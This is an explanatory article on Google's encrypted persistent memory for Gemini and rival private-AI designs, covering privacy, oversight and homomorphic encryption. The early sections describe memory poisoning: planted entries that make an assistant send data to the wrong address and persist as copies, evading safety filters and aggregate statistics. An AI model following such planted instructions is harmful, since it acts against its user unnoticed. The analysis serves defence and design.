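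More devices also mean more requests, which give the attack more chances to work. Suppose a planted entry affects 5% of requests. If the woman makes 20 requests on her phone, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If she makes 60 across her phone, laptop and glasses, the chance rises to about 95%. These figures treat the requests as independent, which exaggerates the risk, because a planted entry mostly affects requests on the same subject.

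An attacker would also have more places to put the text, perhaps including a poster that the glasses can read. But the user needs to correct a shared memory only once, if they can find the bad entry.

### Can users see and correct what the assistant remembers?

Pogorelec quotes Google's statement that data in the memory stays "under your control", but does not mention any way to view, correct or delete individual entries. Ordinary Gemini shows users a summary of what it remembers and lets them change it, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*. Google could build something similar for the encrypted memory, with the device or the enclave decrypting the entries for display.

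Users would need to see the source of each memory more here than in an ordinary service. If an assistant keeps sending contracts for a colleague to the wrong address, a company that can read its users' memories can look for the cause. Google's support staff couldn't, so the user would have to find the false entry herself. She may not recognize it from the address alone, because she may not know the correct one by heart. She has a better chance if the entry also shows that the address came from an email on 3 March, and who sent it.

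Deleting the false entry may not be enough either. If the assistant follows a planted instruction and saves a record of what it did, that record becomes a second copy of the instruction. Destroying the original entry's encryption key would leave the copy readable. The copy may also make the instruction look like something the user has always wanted. Yang and colleagues found that, in runs with tuned attacks, when the assistant retrieved poisoned material in a later session, that material included copies 37% to 63% of the time, depending on the memory system.

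As with summaries, deletion would have to reach these later records. Google could also let users restore the memory to an earlier date, as people do with a computer, but they would lose the good memories saved since then.

### Who notices a harmful answer?

In many cloud services, employees can read a conversation after a user complains or software flags it. Google rules out this access in Private AI Compute, so any check on harmful answers has to run inside the protected system or work without access to the conversation.

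The main check inside the system is the safety filter that NCC Group described. It can block a response that breaks a content policy without a person seeing the response. It is much less likely to stop an assistant from acting on a planted memory, such as one that makes it send an email to the wrong address, because that email looks like any other.

Google's 2025 brief does not mention the filter or how often it makes mistakes. If the service gave 10 million answers a day, even a filter that wrongly blocked only one in 10,000 would block 1,000 legitimate answers a day. No employee could read those answers to find out why they were blocked.

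Google has several other sources of information, each with a gap:

- **Request limits.** The token server can stop a device from flooding the service, but it has no access to what the device asks for. If one user triggers the safety filter 50 times in a night, Google can't ban the device without linking it to its requests, which would undo part of its anonymity.
- **Security monitoring.** Google says it looks for attacks on the system using security signals, information from its threat researchers and analysis by Gemini. This may catch an intruder on a server. Someone asking for dangerous advice could look like any other customer.
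- **User reports.** Google's rule is that data leaves the protected system only if the user intends it to, so a user could choose to send in a bad answer. That helps with bugs and offensive replies, but someone who wanted a dangerous answer has no reason to report getting one.

The memory layer could help deal with users who repeatedly make prohibited requests. An enclave could record each blocked request in the user's own encrypted database and refuse further service after a certain number, without telling Google who the user is. Pogorelec does not report that Google plans to do this.

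### Counting problems without reading conversations

Engineers also need to know whether the service is working. Google limits crash copies and logs, so they have less information than usual when something breaks. For statistics, Google uses confidential federated analytics, in which enclaves add up individual records, such as whether the filter blocked an answer, and release only an anonymous total.

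An exact total can still expose someone. Suppose the filter blocked answers for 1,204 people yesterday, including Anna. An analyst who already knows about the other 1,203 can work out from the total that Anna is the last one. Differential privacy, which Google names as one way to anonymize its totals, prevents this by adding random noise to them.

In this example, the enclave adds or subtracts a random whole number, and each step away from zero is about 1.65 times less likely than the one before. If the true count is 1,204 and the enclave adds 2, it releases 1,206. That result is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 1,204 as it is if the true count is 1,203. An analyst who thought Anna had a 50% chance of being in the count should raise that to 62%, and no released number could raise the estimate further. The total is still accurate enough to be useful, since the noise is only about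 2 on average.

In general, a method *M* is differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any possible result *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) = *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) = *S*).

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more noise. Here it is 0.5, because *e*^0.5 is about 1.65. Google's brief does not give the value Google uses.

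The value of *ε* matters because privacy losses add up. If the enclave releases a new total every day for ten days, and Anna is either in all of them or in none, *ε* grows to 5. The factor becomes *e*^5, or about 148, and in the worst case the analyst's estimate of the chance that Anna is included could rise from 50% to 99%. A system that publishes regular statistics must therefore limit the combined loss for each person.

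Totals of this kind are useful for detecting common faults. If a new version of Gemini doubled the number of blocked answers from 1,204 to 2,408, noise of about 2 would not hide the change. But if three people received instructions for making a poison, the released number could easily be 1 or 5, and it wouldn't show what the instructions were. The enclaves can also count only what Google has programmed them to count, so they would probably record a successful memory attack as an ordinary answer.

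### Should anyone be able to look?

One view is that a system like this removes a check on dangerous use. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent by themselves. Anthropic investigated, identified the accounts and banned them. A filter that judges one answer at a time is poorly suited to catching that kind of misuse, and a company that can't connect a user's requests would struggle to investigate it.

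James Comey, then director of the FBI, made a related argument about phones in 2014, warning that encryption was keeping investigators from evidence that a court had allowed them to collect.

The opposing view is that reading private conversations does more harm than it prevents. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and other computer security experts argued that special access for the authorities creates weaknesses that criminals and hostile governments can also exploit. The argument is stronger for an assistant with a memory, because anyone who misused that access could read years of medical questions and private messages. People might also stop asking about an illness or a violent partner if they thought a stranger could read the question.

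Businesses have similar worries. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that concern about data privacy grew in September after public disputes over what customer data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had seen and kept. Cohere responded with a service whose data it says it can't read. Cohere and Google have a commercial reason to argue for privacy, and the FBI had a professional reason to argue the other side.

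An encrypted phone will store a criminal's plans, but Gemini can refuse to help write them, and the safety filter can block the result. So Private AI Compute keeps some protection against misuse even if nobody can read the sessions. Google does lose a way to find out when both safeguards have failed and who took advantage.

How much that matters depends on what people can do with the service. Summaries of recordings and timely suggestions are of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, so the case for privacy looks strong for the features Google launched in 2025. It is weaker for a general assistant that can write code and act on the user's behalf. Google's example of moving a conversation between a phone and the web suggests that it may want to build toward such an assistant.

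As a compromise, the enclave could release a conversation to human reviewers only if the filter found strong signs of serious danger. Google could then no longer promise that only the user can read the data. It could also widen the definition of danger later, by choice or under government pressure. If Google published the filter's rules and phones connected only to servers running those rules, users could at least find out about a change before sending anything more.

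## How does it compare with other ways of giving an assistant a memory?

Google's persistent memory layer is one of several ways to give an assistant a memory. The ordinary Gemini app already has one, but Google can read it. Apple and Meta run private cloud services that store nothing, so the user's device has to supply the background for each request. TikTok has published code for a design that resembles Google's, and Cohere sells a private service to businesses. An assistant could also keep its memory entirely on the phone. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, might one day make the enclave unnecessary.

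| Design | Where the memory is | Who holds the key | Who or what can read it during use | What outsiders can check | In service in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini memory | Google's servers | Google | Google's systems, and human reviewers for some chats | Very little | Yes |
| Google's persistent memory layer | Google's servers | The user's devices, according to Google | Software in enclaves | A public software record, but perhaps not the programs | No announced product |
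| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Outside the service | No stored memory to unlock | Software on protected servers | The programs, and whether the servers run them | Yes |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp chats on the phone | No stored memory to unlock | Software in enclaves | Software fingerprints in an outside log | Yes |
| TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute | Encrypted server storage | The user | Software in enclaves | Source code and attestation reports | Published code, no named product |
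| Cohere's Model Vault | Outside the service | The business customer | Software in enclaves | Attestation reports, with code to follow | Yes |
| Android's AISeal | The phone | The phone | Software in the phone's enclave | Much of the underlying Android code | Introduced, but running models inside it is still planned |
| Homomorphic encryption | Any server | The user | Only the user | The mathematics and the open-source tools | Demonstrations with small models |

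### Gemini's ordinary memory

Suppose the woman with the bookcase had asked the ordinary Gemini app about her side panel. With her history turned on, Google would save the conversation in her account, and she could open it later on her laptop. Ordinary Gemini can already do something close to Google's second example, moving a conversation between a mobile device and the web. If she lost both devices, she could sign in on a new one and still find her chats.

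Gemini builds its memory from this history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini can refer to old chats and draw "personalised insights" from them, including from sensitive information. Google deletes the history after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

Google can read all of this. Human reviewers, some at outside companies, check a portion of the chats for quality and safety. Google removes the link to the user's account before sending a chat to an outside company. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google could therefore still have a conversation about the woman's diabetes after she deleted it, if it had been reviewed, and the conversation might still identify her if she had mentioned her name.

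Until November 2026, one setting, Keep Activity, controlled both whether Google saved a user's chats and whether it trained AI models on them. Google turned it on by default for adults. Turning it off also disconnected Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and other apps, so people who objected to training had to give up much of what made the assistant personal.

McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported on 17 November that Google was splitting the setting into one control for the history and another for training on text and uploads. Users can therefore keep their chats without letting Google train on them. Google planned to introduce the change worldwide over the following weeks.

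Reports disagree about the defaults. McNeal writes that both new settings are off by default. *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that they are off for people who had already turned off Keep Activity, while everyone else's history stays on. HelenTech's Japanese report, *Google、Gemini アプリで履歴の保存と AI モデルの学習への利用を個別に設定可能に*, also links the "off" position to the old setting. This second account is more likely to be right, since it would be odd for Google to switch off history for everyone who had been using it. It is still unclear whether Google will keep training on those people's chats until they object.

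The same update made Gemini's most private mode, in which the user turns off the history, less private. Google used to keep these chats for 72 hours. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, reports that it will now keep them for up to two months. Сизов says the change also applies to temporary chats, and puts the comparable periods at up to 30 days for OpenAI and 30 days by default for Anthropic. Google says it needs the chats to respond to users, process feedback and protect its services and users, but it did not answer questions about what prompted the change.

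Opting out of training limits what Google may do with a chat, but Google can still read it. A court could order Google to hand over the readable text, and an intruder could steal it without attacking an enclave.

### Apple's servers keep nothing

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that presented the design, the company's engineers set themselves five requirements:

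- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards, even for finding faults.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits, and not only company rules, protect the data. The protection must not depend on outside components such as the equipment that distributes traffic.
- No privileged access: Apple's staff have no way around the protection, even during an emergency.
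- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user without a broad attack on the whole system, which Apple would be likely to notice.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers are running it.

Apple prefers end-to-end encryption for the most sensitive data in its cloud, but a large AI model needs readable data. Apple therefore insists on stateless processing, which keeps the data readable only briefly and aims to leave no trace of it.

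It uses software to delete data on time, but each server also picks new random keys for its data storage whenever it restarts and never saves the old ones. If a fault wrote part of a request to storage, the next restart would make that data unreadable. Google can't protect a memory database this way, because the database has to stay readable after a restart.

Apple's assistant still needs personal background, which the device has to send with each request. When Apple presented its AI features in June 2024, it described an index on the device that finds relevant information across the user's apps. The device can attach this information to a request, and Apple's servers delete it after answering. Apple has since rebuilt its AI models and may have changed the index, but it stated in June 2026 that all five requirements still applied to the cloud service.

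Continuity then depends on the devices sharing data with each other. The woman's laptop could resume at step seven only if her phone had already sent it the note, for example through a synchronised notes app.

Non-targetability is probably the hardest of the five requirements to combine with a memory. An iPhone encrypts each request for a small group of servers. The system that suggests those servers has no information about who is asking, so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

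Suppose an attacker controls one server in 100, and each request goes to a server at random. On average, the attacker would read one of a user's 100 requests. If each request also gave the server a key to everything the user had stored, a single request to the attacker's server would expose the whole memory. The chance that at least one of 100 requests reaches that server is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 requests, it is about 95%. Random routing therefore protects a stateless service well, but it probably wouldn't protect the memory of someone who used an assistant every day for a year.

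Apple also promised outsiders more to examine than Google offered in 2025. Its commitments covered:

- the complete programs on the servers, including the operating system, with their fingerprints in a public log
- a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac
- the source code of some parts that are critical for security
- rewards for important findings

Apple devices send data to a server only if its software matches an entry in the log, whereas Google's phones relied on Google's internal systems for this check. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the program, so outsiders might know for a while that new software was running without being able to inspect it.

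### Apple's service in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. It had worked with Google to build its newest models from Gemini technology. It wanted to use Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software for the user.

These servers combine Intel processors with NVIDIA AI chips. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that Google's Titan chip helps check each machine as it starts. They add that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the underlying machines, so outsiders can inspect a layer that Google would normally keep private.

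Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add an altered machine unnoticed. Apple also decides which software its devices will trust. Google supplies the buildings and helps protect the machines, but it can't approve a modified version of Apple's software.

Google has thus helped another company build a private AI service in Google's data centres whose software outsiders can inspect. Outsiders could not inspect Private AI Compute's software in this way in 2025. Because the other company's servers use NVIDIA chips, the example is weaker evidence of what Google could do with its TPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla expect the work to benefit all Google Cloud customers but do not mention Private AI Compute.

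Some of the protections Apple described in June were still planned. The company said it would introduce the full set gradually during a preview over the summer.

### TikTok, WhatsApp and Cohere

TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute comes closest to Google's memory layer because it covers storage as well as processing. TikTok employees Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented it in *Private AI* at a privacy engineering conference on 2 June, more than three months before Google's announcement. The design processes requests in enclaves, separates users' identities from their requests, and includes private storage and a user-controlled encryption key. Sun and Guzzo gave a private chatbot as an example.

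The term "user-controlled" raises the same difficulty as Google's claim that keys stay on devices, but TikTok released its code in December 2025, so outsiders can check how the software handles the key. The attestation reports are meant to show whether a live service runs that code. Sun and Guzzo do not name a TikTok product that uses the system.

Meta took the stateless approach for WhatsApp. Its engineers described Private Processing in April 2025 as a way to offer AI features without giving Meta access to people's messages, and WhatsApp began offering summaries of unread messages that June. The phone checks the server's software against a log kept by another company, then sends the messages to an enclave. The design bars the service from retaining access to the messages after the session ends, so it can summarise 80 messages from a family group but doesn't accumulate information about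 the family from month to month. The chats remain stored on the phone.

Businesses, by contrast, often already hold years of records and want an AI model to work on them without the supplier seeing them. Kerner reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. For customers with such concerns, Cohere added enclave protection to Model Vault on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge.

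Each Model Vault customer has a separate installation. The customer's data travels encrypted to a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which works with NVIDIA AI chips that are also protected. Only the customer can decrypt the answer. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, and an Intel service compares the machine's configuration with approved values. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at startup. If it happens only at startup, a report attached to a later answer would be weaker evidence than it appears.

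Model Vault, as Kerner describes it, protects the processing and leaves the customer to store the memory. A law firm could keep its case files in its own database and send the relevant pages with each question. If an employee lost a laptop, the firm's IT department could restore access, which is much easier than recovering a key that existed only on the laptop. But the firm could also read what the employee had told the assistant. Google's design for consumers has no administrator who could restore a user's access or read what they had told the assistant.

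### Keeping the memory on the phone

AISeal, the phone enclave Google introduced in October 2026, would let a memory stay on the phone. The personal data Ang and Jiang have in mind may include an "on-device knowledge graph", a map of how someone's emails, messages, appointments and activity in different apps relate to each other.

Several services can share AISeal's protected virtual machine, which saves working memory and battery power. One is the database, for which phone makers can use their own software. Another is an assistant that combines the user's data with an AI model, but Ang and Jiang describe running the model inside the vault only as a future integration.

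A phone also limits how large the model can be. If each parameter (a number learned in training) takes up half a byte, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 gigabytes of working memory, which fits on a phone with 16 gigabytes. A model with 400 billion needs 200 gigabytes. Difficult requests therefore either get a weaker answer on the phone or go to the cloud.

The memory itself is much smaller. Suppose a user has stored 100,000 pieces of text, each 1,000 characters long. The text takes up about 100 megabytes. Each piece might also have a list of 768 four-byte numbers that represents its meaning, and these lists add about 300 megabytes. A phone and a laptop could each hold a full copy.

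A text memory could stay on the user's devices even if the model has to run in the cloud. The devices could exchange encrypted updates through Google's servers, and each could search its own copy. When the woman asked about her bookcase, her phone would find the ten most relevant pieces and send them to a stateless version of Private AI Compute. An attacker inside the enclave would get those ten pieces instead of a key to all 100,000. The claim that keys stay exclusively on users' devices would also be literally true.

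A synchronised memory on the user's own devices is a much stronger alternative to the memory layer than the saved lists that Google considers a workaround, but it has costs too:

- A new laptop would have to download the whole memory before it could search it, and a borrowed computer should never hold a copy.
- A model working through a long task might search the memory 50 times. If each search needed a trip to the phone and back that took a tenth of a second, the searches would add five seconds.
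- Changes made on two devices at once could conflict. If the woman finished step eight on her phone while her laptop was offline, the laptop might still have her at step seven.
- Video could outgrow a phone quickly. At one gigabyte an hour, glasses that recorded for two hours a day would produce 730 gigabytes a year.

Storing an assistant's memory on a server has a clear advantage when the memory is made of video. The benefit for a mostly text memory is convenience, and to get it the user has to give an enclave access to the whole database.

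### Computing without decrypting

All the cloud designs above let some software on a server read the user's data. With homomorphic encryption, the server would compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user could decrypt.

The toy numbers from Google's anonymous tokens show how this is possible. Suppose a phone publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To encrypt a number, the phone cubes it, divides by 33 and takes the remainder. To decrypt, it raises the encrypted number to the seventh power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33.

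1. The phone wants a server to multiply 2 by 4. It encrypts them as 8 and 31 and sends those two numbers.
2. The server multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248. Dividing by 33 leaves 17, which it sends back.
3. The phone decrypts 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4.

The server has done the multiplication without the secret number. In this example, it could still find 2 and 4 by encrypting every possible number and comparing the results. Practical schemes prevent this by adding randomness and using far larger numbers.

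The toy version can also only multiply, whereas an AI model has to add as well. Modern schemes can do both, but the randomness they add during encryption grows with each step and would eventually make the answer unrecoverable. For long calculations, the server has to reduce this randomness periodically without decrypting anything, which takes a lot of computation.

Kun (2026) writes in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that converting a program to work efficiently on encrypted data normally takes a team of cryptographers. In August 2026, he presented HEIR, Google's open-source tool for automating the work. It converts trained AI models to accept encrypted inputs. His four examples were recommending content, detecting credit card fraud, spotting attacks on a network and recognising the spoken word that activates an assistant. None of these narrow tasks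 involves writing an answer in sentences.

Kun says the overhead is "nontrivial" but falling rapidly. NCC Group estimated that a modern AI model would need millions to billions of times more computation. At that rate, an answer that now takes two seconds would take between 23 days and about 63 years on the same hardware. Several of Google's partners are developing special chips for the purpose, but even a chip 1,000 times faster would need 33 minutes in the best case.

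Homomorphic encryption might be useful sooner for finding memories than for writing answers. Comparing a question with a stored piece of text mostly means multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the results. The server would have to compare the question with every stored piece to avoid learning which ones matched. For 100,000 pieces and lists of 768 numbers, that is about 77 million multiplications. A model that uses 400 billion parameters to produce each word needs about 5,000 times as many multiplications per word.

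The phone could decrypt the scores and fetch the best matches through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching records without revealing to the server which ones were requested. Kun lists this technique among Google's existing privacy tools. An enclave would still have to read the few matching pieces to write the answer, but it would never receive the key to the database.

The server could search while all the user's devices were offline, because it doesn't need the secret key to do so. If an airline cancelled her flight during that time, the server could compare the airline's email with her encrypted preferences. But the result would stay encrypted until one of her devices came back online, so the server couldn't use it to choose a new flight.
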